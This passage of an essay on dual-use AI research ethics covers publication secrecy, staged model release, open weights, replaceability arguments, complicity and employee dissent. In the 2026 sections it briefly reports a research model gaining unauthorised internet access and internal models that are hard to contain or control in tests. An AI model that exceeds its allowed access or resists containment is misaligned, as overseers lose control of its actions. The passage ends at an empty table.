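A mistaken news report also persuaded the French that an American team had already announced the main result. On 22 April the French published their next paper, which estimated that each split released between three and four neutrons (the true number is about 2.5). The paper helped prompt scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries began official research.

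Szilard had more success with smaller secrets. In early 1940 he withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor, and he asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbed very few neutrons. The measurement mattered because a reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, persuaded him to keep the number secret. German scientists later measured carbon wrongly, gave up on it and turned to a much scarcer material. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

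The journals extended secrecy to the whole field. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* published a revealing result by two scientists who had not seen its connection with the bomb, and physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had recently joined a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote to editors on his own initiative. He proposed that they send papers on uranium to a committee of physicists, who would decide whether to release them or circulate them privately. Withheld papers would eventually be published with their original dates. Within weeks the reviewing committee controlled all American publication on the subject, without government involvement.

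Breit succeeded partly because the German army was defeating France, which made the danger impossible to ignore. His plan also removed several of Joliot-Curie's objections. Editors could hold all the papers, so scientists no longer had to trust every competitor to stay silent, and they could still get credit for their discoveries. Szilard had suggested paying young physicists extra, since they sacrificed the most by not publishing. It also helped that few laboratories could do such experiments and that some of the secrets, such as the figure for carbon, were difficult to guess.

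Fermi's silence also worked partly through luck, since it would have gained little if the Germans had measured carbon correctly. The general idea of a chain reaction was already in the newspapers, and no journal could have withdrawn it. Withholding therefore works best when the withheld result is hard to find independently and everyone capable of finding it has a reason to stay quiet. AI researchers rarely have either advantage, because many groups work on similar methods and anyone can post a paper online without an editor's approval.

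### What reviewers look for today

Biology journals later tried a peacetime version of Breit's scheme. In 2003, 32 journals agreed on guidelines for changing or rejecting papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefits. By 2009 they had apparently rejected none on security grounds, according to work that Bezuidenhout and Rappert cite. The Nature group of journals gave only about 15 papers a special security review in 2005 and 2006. In late 2011 the American biosecurity board took the unusual step of recommending that journals remove details from bird flu research, but it reversed its advice in March 2012.

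These figures might mean that dangerous papers are rare, or that reviewers fail to recognise them. Bezuidenhout and Rappert also question whether anyone can judge the risk one paper at a time, since a dangerous capability may come from many harmless-looking results.

AI conferences began to ask about harm in 2020, when NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos studied a sample of 300 statements. The statements covered bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but varied greatly in how specific they were and whether they suggested remedies. Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from the whole conference and concluded that researchers needed clearer guidance and better incentives to take the task seriously.

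NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021. At the start of 2026, authors submitting papers there had to say whether they had discussed harmful effects and, if they were releasing a high-risk model or dataset, what safeguards they had used. They could answer no if they gave a reason. ICML, another leading conference, still required an impact statement but supplied a standard sentence for authors who saw nothing to highlight. ICLR, a third leading conference, required authors to follow a code of ethics and made a separate ethics statement optional.

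Such rules may lead a careless author to notice a problem, but they apply at submission, when the group has finished the work and often already posted the paper online. Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, argues that because AI is so difficult to govern, researchers should assess the risk of misuse early in a project. The scam-email group, for example, could have decided before training its model who would be allowed to have it.

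### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text fairly convincingly. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and product reviews, so it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the larger ones. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers studied possible misuse and ways to detect the model's writing.

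By November 2019, OpenAI had found no strong evidence that GPT-2 was being misused. Its detector recognised about 95 percent of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. The nine-month delay gave researchers time to study misuse and detection, but no one could tell whether withholding the model had prevented any harm, because the lack of strong evidence could mean that the delay discouraged abuse or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous.

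Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version in August, to show that a malicious group could do the same. For *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) interviewed one of the students, Aaron Gokaslan, who complained that computer security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and eventually released the full model so that others could develop defences.

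Both sides borrowed from computer security. OpenAI called its policy an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public, so that the maker has time to fix it. OpenAI could warn the public about GPT-2, but no company could write a fix for people's willingness to believe fluent text.

### When publication helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publishing a result gives more help to people who want to do harm or to those trying to stop them. Publication helps attackers little if they could easily have found the result themselves, or if they lack the skill to use it. It most helps attackers who can use a result but could not have discovered it. Who these attackers are depends on what researchers release. A new idea mainly helps experts, working code helps people with less skill, and trained weights help those who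 cannot afford to train a model.

Defenders gain little from publication if they already knew about the threat. If they didn't, the benefit depends on how many people will start working on a solution, whether a good one exists and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it.

This test usually favors publishing software flaws. Attackers have a good chance of finding a flaw themselves, the maker can often repair it within weeks, and computers can install the repair automatically. Publishing a flaw after a short delay therefore tends to make people safer.

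Other kinds of flaw are harder to repair. In 2003 a security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete solution was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. In biology, defence is sometimes harder still, because scientists have not found a vaccine for some viruses despite decades of work. Publishing how to make such a virus more dangerous would help attackers far more than defenders. If a treatment could follow quickly, publication might be worth the risk.

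AI models that imitate people pose a different problem. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. This worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Software might detect artificial voices, but using it widely could mean monitoring private calls and falsely accusing ordinary callers. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. When the Grover team removed the fake articles that its detector caught, the rest were harder to detect until the team trained the detector on them.

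Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will worsen misuse in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. They consider only deliberate misuse and leave out most benefits of open research, so they do not conclude that researchers should keep all such results secret.

Their contrast between AI and software has weakened since 2020, because AI models now find software flaws themselves. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a list of safety research priorities by experts from 13 countries, reports that new models abruptly raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent. A rule that gives each software maker a few weeks to fix a flaw works less well when thousands are found at once. Such models could still help defenders more than attackers, but only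 if defenders get them first and can fix flaws as fast as the models find them.

### The argument over open weights

Supporters of open-weight models say that secrecy also has dangers. Outside researchers can examine an open model and may find faults that its developer missed or chose not to disclose. Openness lets the public see what laboratories are working on, which Shevlane and Dafoe consider necessary for holding the laboratories to account. It also gives universities and small firms wider access.

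There is also a political argument for downloadable models. If a handful of companies control the strongest models, they and their governments can decide who may use them, for what purpose and at what price. A newspaper or foreign hospital that loses its account has no alternative. Downloadable models limit that power because nobody can take away a copy that has already been downloaded.

The same fact is also an argument for restraint, because the developer cannot take the weights back if the model turns out to be dangerous. The Singapore Consensus accepts that open weights have unique benefits for research and adaptation, but links powerful open models to many incidents of misuse. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is currently the safeguard that is hardest for users to undo. Developers therefore have to do much of the safety work before release, including testing whether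 they can retrain the model for harmful purposes.

A company can publish withheld model weights later but cannot recall them once they are public, which is a good reason to wait when the possible harm is large. Irreversibility alone does not justify withholding, since GPT-2 cannot be recalled either and its release did no known serious damage. Advocates of openness also have reason to worry that a company will call every delay temporary and keep extending it, especially if it makes money by selling access. Setting a fixed date to reconsider the decision, with outsiders taking part, would address some of that worry.

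### What withholding buys in 2026

The Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models trail the most advanced closed models by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. Withholding therefore only delays access to a capability.

The same delay can be valuable for one capability and nearly useless for another. Three months would be enough to repair a known set of software flaws if the makers were told about them immediately and had people free to work on them. A year might allow a bank to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, but neither period would be enough to change how millions of families respond to a phone call from a relative in distress. A delay also does little good if the developer neither gives defenders early access nor tells them what to prepare for.

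The developer of the leading open-weight model can also gain time by withholding its weights, but only until another open developer builds an equally capable model.

The estimate of 3 to 12 months comes from common benchmarks, which may not measure the ability that matters for a particular harm. The lag also depends on what the leading companies publish. A company that keeps its weights secret but describes its training method in detail may help others catch up faster, so it should consider the paper and the weights together.

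Because the lag is short, each developer is tempted to conclude that holding back is pointless and that someone else will soon release the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this when deciding and ask which policy they would want the whole field to follow. If every laboratory bases its decision on what the others will do, they may all publish something that each would have preferred to withhold.

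## The argument that someone else would do it anyway

The temptation to publish because a rival soon will is one case of replaceability, which often serves as an excuse for harmful work. Written out in full, the excuse has five steps:

1. If I refuse to do this work, someone else will do it.
2. They will do it just as soon, and it will cause just as much harm.
3. So the same harm will happen whether or not I refuse.
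4. Doing harmful work is wrong only if refusing would prevent some of the harm.
5. So it is not wrong for me to do it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to dispute either the prediction about other people or the moral principle in step 4.

### Three claims in similar words

"Someone else will do it" shows at most that the work is permissible, and only if someone else is nearly certain to do it. Often that is less certain than it looks. When Fermi kept his carbon measurement secret in 1940, German physicists made their own but got the number wrong.

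"Someone worse will do it" is a stronger claim than "someone else will do it." If it is true, refusing makes things worse, and a conscientious person may even have a duty to take the job. Galliott used this argument to defend designing weapons. It requires more knowledge, because the researcher must be sure that the rival would do more damage. The researcher must also know that a careful person in the job would be free to act differently, since an engineer whose manager overrules every objection does no more good than a careless one.

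Anyone who says "It will come only slightly later" concedes that refusing makes a difference and disputes only its size. A month's delay can help a lot, but only if someone uses the month to fix the problem.

### George and the keener rival

The philosopher Bernard Williams described the best-known case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health and small children, and he cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague points out that the laboratory's work will continue whatever George does, and that if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will probably speed up the research.

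Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best overall results, so they would say George should take the job, because his family gains and the weapons arrive more slowly. Williams disagreed. He believed that people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, whereas a utilitarian sees no basic difference between George doing weapons research and George failing to prevent his rival from doing it. George's opposition to these weapons is also one of the convictions around which he has built his life. If he must set it aside whenever other people's plans change which act has the best results, his actions no longer come from his own convictions, which Williams called an attack on his integrity.

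A utilitarian can answer that George is putting his conscience ahead of the people whom the faster research may kill. Williams did not think integrity always outweighs the consequences. In a companion case, a traveller, Jim, can save nineteen villagers from a firing squad by shooting a twentieth himself, and Williams thought Jim probably should. One plausible difference is that the nineteen will certainly die within minutes if Jim refuses, whereas George would have to work against his convictions for years, and the benefit of his working slowly is remote and uncertain.

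Integrity gives a researcher with settled objections a reason to refuse, even if nobody else notices, but it gives none to a researcher who has no objection to the work. An appeal to integrity also leaves out the effects a refusal can have on other people, which may be large when the person leaving is well known, as Joseph Rotblat became after he left the atomic bomb project.

### Glover on making no difference

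The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He separated the claim that someone else will do it from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter.

Glover answered the second claim by imagining a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl. The next week, the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a noticeable difference to anyone. Glover thought it absurd to conclude that the bandits have stopped doing wrong. A harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the total. An engineer who makes a surveillance system one percent more accurate is in much the same position as one of these bandits.

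The bean example does not settle whether people should refuse to do harm that someone else would do anyway. If another bandit will take whatever the first hundred leave, a bandit who abstains does not save anyone's lunch. Glover judged acts largely by their results, so he took this excuse seriously, but he pointed out that acts usually have side effects. A person who joins in makes it easier for the next person to join, and a refusal may encourage others to refuse. He also discussed Alexander Solzhenitsyn's view that we should not spread lies ourselves, even if lies will spread anyway. Glover saw its appeal, but worried that people who live by it may be keeping themselves free of wrongdoing while others suffer as a result.

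### Complicity without making a difference

Ordinary judgements about crime count against step 4 of the argument. A getaway driver is guilty of taking part in a robbery even if the gang had another driver waiting outside. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the 1945 bombing of Dresden, which involved so many aircraft that no single crew made much difference to the destruction. Kutz holds that each airman still shares responsibility because each knowingly joined a common plan.

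On this view, a company that trains a face-recognition model for a ministry that jails journalists cannot defend itself by saying that a competitor would have signed the contract.

Yet people can be right to take part in a wrong. A clerk in that ministry might stay in order to warn the people on the arrest list. The lives saved justify the clerk's choice, and the ease with which the ministry could hire another clerk adds nothing to the defence. Complicity therefore makes it a very weak excuse that someone else would do the work, but it does not rule out the excuse that someone worse would do it.

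### A worked example

Suppose a company is building a system that a welfare agency will use for two years to detect fraud. The system will wrongly cut off ten families a month. If the lead researcher leaves, there is a 90 percent chance that the company finds a replacement and finishes one month late, and a 10 percent chance that it gives up. A researcher who stays can win enough changes to spare one family a month. (All these numbers are invented.)

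A one-month delay spares 10 families, and abandoning the project spares 240. Leaving spares an average of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 240 = 33 families. Staying spares 24, so the researcher should leave. The table varies one input at a time.

| Change | Families spared by leaving | Families spared by staying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 24 | Leave |
| 95 percent chance of replacement | 21.5 | 24 | Stay |
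| Delay of three months | 51 | 24 | Leave |
| Twenty families harmed a month, two of them spared by staying | 66 | 48 | Leave |
| Staying spares two families a month instead of one | 33 | 48 | Stay |

The choice depends mainly on the chance of replacement and the good done by staying. A higher monthly harm raises both totals but doesn't change which choice is better. The delay matters less than one might expect, since the two choices would tie even without it. Most of the benefit of leaving comes from the one-in-ten chance that the project collapses.

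If replacement were certain, leaving would spare only ten families, and the researcher would need to spare only eleven in two years to justify staying. The decision would then depend entirely on how much good the researcher does by staying, which is the hardest input to check and the easiest to exaggerate, because the researcher's salary depends on staying. A researcher who stays for this reason could write down which changes they expect to achieve and by when, and leave if those changes don't happen.

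### When everyone reasons this way

The chance of replacement, which the worked example takes as given, depends partly on how many other people accept the same argument. If every laboratory publishes a dangerous result because it expects the others to, each has predicted correctly, but only because they all reasoned the same way.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a table of payoffs to set out this trap as people who favour racing see it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.) If two developers both hold back, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each developer scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 points each instead of 3.

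Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this picture is wrong. They argue that racing is far more dangerous than its supporters admit, even for the winner, and that a developer's own behaviour affects whether its rival races at all. They write mainly about states, as does *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), which questions whether China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. But a company can also provoke its competitors into racing.

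Developers should look for a way to hold back together, because one who refuses alone may still gain nothing. Many of the people doing the work seem to agree. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development.

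### The case for staying at the frontier

Anthropic has based its strategy on the claim that someone worse would build powerful AI if it did not. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith call the strategy "a calculated bet". They write that if powerful AI is coming regardless, "it's better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the frontier to less careful developers. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

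A follow-up essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), gives a more hopeful reason. It describes a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company shows that careful practices are possible and rivals copy them. This happens partly through recruitment. Amodei asks new employees who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. George, by taking the job, could slow down only his own laboratory, while Anthropic hopes to change its competitors.

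A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, illustrated the argument with rough numbers. If things have an 80 percent chance of going right when Anthropic develops the technology quickly, but only a 60 percent chance when anyone else in the race does, then Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone.

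This calculation assumes that Anthropic will win if it stays in the race. If it has only an even chance of winning, the figure for staying falls to 70 percent. The calculation also assumes that stopping would not change what the others do. If stopping could lead to a general slowdown, and a slowdown would give a 95 percent chance of success, then stopping would be better than staying at 70 percent as long as the chance of a slowdown was above about 29 percent. Nobody knows the real numbers, but people who disagree about whether Anthropic should stop often disagree about how likely stopping is to cause a slowdown.

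### The charge that it feeds the race

Amodei admits that a leading company can pull others more strongly towards better practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers this a poor trade. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as to adopt better practices, and that even the best of these practices are still woefully inadequate. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set a good example from second place.

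*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes another complaint, in which one critic accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. The company later released models that it described as frontier models. If the charge is fair, it shows how the argument can come to justify more and more. A careful company may join the field to influence it, then find that influence requires being close to the front, and then that it requires being in front. The company can defend each step by saying that someone worse would otherwise take its place.

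Stopping also need not be permanent. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. This plan tests whether someone else really would do it anyway. It is risky if the pause loses a lead that can't be regained. Amodei rejects any pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

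### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026. In August, as Axios reported, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The argument that someone else would do the work anyway was hardly relevant to the second pause, since OpenAI was dealing with a fault in its own containment, and a rival's models could not make that fault less dangerous.

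Anthropic chose to delay without any such emergency. The company postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work and has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It will not use a model that advances the frontier in research on improving future models for 14 days after training it.

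Amodei called a six-week postponement very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the postponement delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

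The estimate of two to three days assumes that Anthropic's research and development continues while one training run waits. It is therefore good evidence that a partial pause does little, but weak evidence about what would happen if Anthropic stopped entirely, so it does not show that one company's restraint is pointless. Under the same assumption, a six-week pause costs the company less than six weeks of progress, because its researchers can keep improving the methods that the next model will use.

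The 14-day wait could matter more, because it would apply again with each new frontier model. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects that research to be fully automated about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even a 60-day wait would add only about four months, because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

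These figures measure only time. They leave out the value of what Anthropic does with that time, such as preventing a theft of its weights that would give a rival the model immediately. They also leave out the example Anthropic sets, which is the main benefit the Race to the Top is supposed to produce.

The evidence for that benefit is mixed. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the leaders of some other large AI companies joined the call within two days of Amodei's September essay. Anthropic also gave outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and Amodei notes that a White House accord has advocated similar steps across the industry. But companies can call for a slowdown without delaying their own work, and the accord may have had other causes. Constantin reported that, the day before Anthropic announced its postponement, Google DeepMind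 credited self-improvement for its Gemini model's latest leap.

Restraint may cost a company less than people who make this argument assume. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay. This was a single day, and share prices move for many reasons, so the rise may not have been a response to the delay.

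Rivals who might follow the example also need to know that the delay is real. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Outsiders cannot easily tell. After earlier slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had told Fortune (2026) that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and companies that use the extra time for serious preventive controls. No company can provide such pacing alone, and competitors who try to coordinate it may run into antitrust law.

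## Refusing, resigning and speaking out

Researchers who object to a project can decline a task, leave, argue with their managers or tell outsiders what is happening, without waiting for rival companies to agree to slow down. What they ought to do depends partly on how complicit they already are.

### Degrees of complicity

Complicity means sharing the blame for another's wrong by contributing to it. Christopher Kutz tests for it by asking whether a person knowingly joined a common plan. This test suits the Dresden bomber crews better than an engineer who improves a chatbot's ability to read maps. Even if an army later uses the chatbot to pick targets, the engineer joined a plan to improve a product, not to bomb anyone.

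In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that a person need only contribute knowingly to a wrong to be complicit in it. One of their main cases is the Rwandan refugee camps of 1994, where aid workers fed and treated people, but their supplies also sustained the militias that had carried out the genocide and now controlled the camps. The French branch of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew, while other aid workers stayed. Lepora and Goodin think complicity counts against an act without always making it wrong overall, since patients may die if the doctors leave.

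In their account, blame rises with how bad the wrong is, how much a person contributes to it, and how knowingly and freely they do so. These factors roughly multiply, so someone who could not have known about the wrong bears no blame, however important their work was. A contribution counts for more if it is central to the wrong and for less if anyone could have supplied it.

Suppose an army uses a company's model in targeting. If the targeting is wrong, the engineer who tuned the model on drone footage is heavily complicit, and the payroll clerk hardly at all. A researcher who improved the model's general reasoning before the company had military customers did nothing wrong, but continuing that work after learning of the military contract is a knowing contribution. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a Google DeepMind researcher on this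 change: "the things I've pushed to improve might be used in very different ways".

### Four ways to object

Internal dissent means arguing against a decision from within the organisation. A researcher who sees a serious danger should normally try this first, because the researcher usually sacrifices little by doing so and managers may learn something they don't know.

Conscientious refusal means declining a task on moral grounds while keeping the job. A researcher may refuse whenever the objection is sincere and the refusal endangers nobody. They must refuse when the task would make them contribute knowingly and substantially to a grave wrong, with no comparable good to justify it.

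Resignation ends a person's contribution to everything the employer does. People are nearly always free to leave, although the only engineer who can shut down a faulty system should hand over that responsibility first. Leaving becomes a duty when the job as a whole is wrong and there is little hope of changing it from inside.

A promise can make that duty apply sooner. Alex Turner, who resigned from DeepMind over its military contract, wrote in Transformer about colleagues who had pledged not to support autonomous weapons. Turner thought they could honestly explain why staying was consistent with the pledge, explain why they no longer stood by it, or quit.

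Whistleblowing means disclosing inside information about danger or wrongdoing to someone who can act on it. It usually breaks a confidence, so it needs a stronger justification than refusing or resigning. The philosopher Richard De George held that employees may blow the whistle if the harm is serious, they have told their superior and they have exhausted the internal channels. They are obliged to do so only if they also have documents to prove their case and good reason to think going public will work.

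De George holds that a researcher who expects the public to ignore a warning has no duty to give it. Michael Davis, another philosopher, argued in 1996 that the duty comes from complicity rather than the power to prevent harm. In his view, people whose own work contributes to a serious wrong must reveal it in order to stop taking part. Davis better explains why the person who built a dangerous system owes more than a colleague who only heard about it, but De George's rule is fairer to a junior engineer who might lose a career and change nothing.

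### Rotblat and the colleagues who stayed

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build a bomb and thought only an Allied one could deter Hitler from using it. He later recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say at dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. When it became clear late that year that Germany had no bomb, Rotblat asked to leave. Historians know of no other scientist who left Los Alamos on moral grounds before the bomb was ready.

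In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat described why other scientists stayed. Some wanted to find out whether the theory was right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to debate its future afterwards. Some feared for their careers, and most, he believed, were content to let others decide how to use their work.

Curiosity and ambition explain why scientists stayed on the bomb project but do not justify staying. Saving lives could justify it, because it gave them a new reason to build the bomb in place of the German threat. But the scientists who relied on that reason had almost no say in how the bomb would be used. The physicist Robert Wilson called a meeting at Los Alamos about the bomb's consequences, where Oppenheimer argued for finishing it so that the world would know about the weapon before countries agreed on the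 terms of peace. Wilson later regretted that he had not stopped working on the bomb when Germany surrendered.

Szilard stayed at the project's Chicago laboratory and dissented. In July 1945, seventy scientists there signed his petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first publishing surrender terms and giving Japan a chance to accept them. The petition did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

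Rotblat's contribution was neither central nor hard to replace, and his departure did not delay the bomb. Leaving failed to prevent harm, but it makes sense as a way of ending his complicity, because his only reason for contributing had gone. He agreed to hide his real reasons from his colleagues and to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his example could not influence anyone at Los Alamos. It became influential later, through his work in the Pugwash conferences.

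### Project Maven and the right to warn

In 2018, Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage as part of choosing targets. About 4,000 signed a petition and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, and in February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge.

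In 2024, OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which it asked of departing staff. His refusal put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI dropped the demand after press coverage. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop such agreements, to set up an anonymous channel to boards and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. They noted that ordinary whistleblower law protects reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

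Employees who dissent internally can still risk their jobs. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues note that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that other employees will judge for themselves whether it occurred.

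### The protests over military use

Protests by Microsoft employees in 2025 partly succeeded. Employees campaigned for months against the company's work for the Israeli military, and Microsoft fired some of them. In September, the company cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after journalists reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The reporting probably mattered at least as much as the protests.

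The biggest dispute began in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", to ask their own leaders to refuse too, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. At least one senior employee resigned, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

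At Google, Turner tried to prevent a similar deal. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he describes gathering about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and writing a 25-page counterproposal with contract terms and oversight mechanisms. Turner reasoned that Google would not care if a hundred ordinary engineers quit but might listen to ten who were hard to replace. Senior management received the proposal but did not act on it.

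Close to 600 employees, later about a thousand, then signed an open letter asking Google to reject classified work. Google signed a contract anyway in April that allows its models to be used for any lawful government purpose. The contract includes wording that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, but legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. One of them added that Google must remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use.

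In May, DeepMind's British staff asked the company to recognise two unions, aiming to end military use of its AI by Israel and the United States, according to AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). One of the staff, the research engineer Sofia Liguori, had joined to work on electricity grids. She had used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced its Pentagon contract, and she resigned in October, as Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. The researcher Andreas Kirsch left the same month over similar concerns. Google replied that it reviews government contracts against its AI principles and forbids retaliation against staff who raise concerns.

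### Fears about the models themselves

Other employees object to what the companies are building, regardless of who uses it. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after three years of research on training models at Anthropic and OpenAI, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Two of Anthropic's research leaders publicly agreed with parts of his statement but did not leave. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). These statements were public warnings rather than whistleblowing because they disclosed opinions more than confidential information.

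Some staff campaigns have management's support. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the July statement on pacing AI development. Signing it therefore took less courage than opposing a contract that management had decided to accept.

By November, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether anyone should release the next models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, because the models were hard to contain or control in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit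 first.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The report does not show how many of the thousands of employees share these fears. But if companies keep their strongest models in-house, their staff will be nearly the only people who can warn the public about them.

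### What protects a researcher who speaks

| Law | Status | Whom it protects | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
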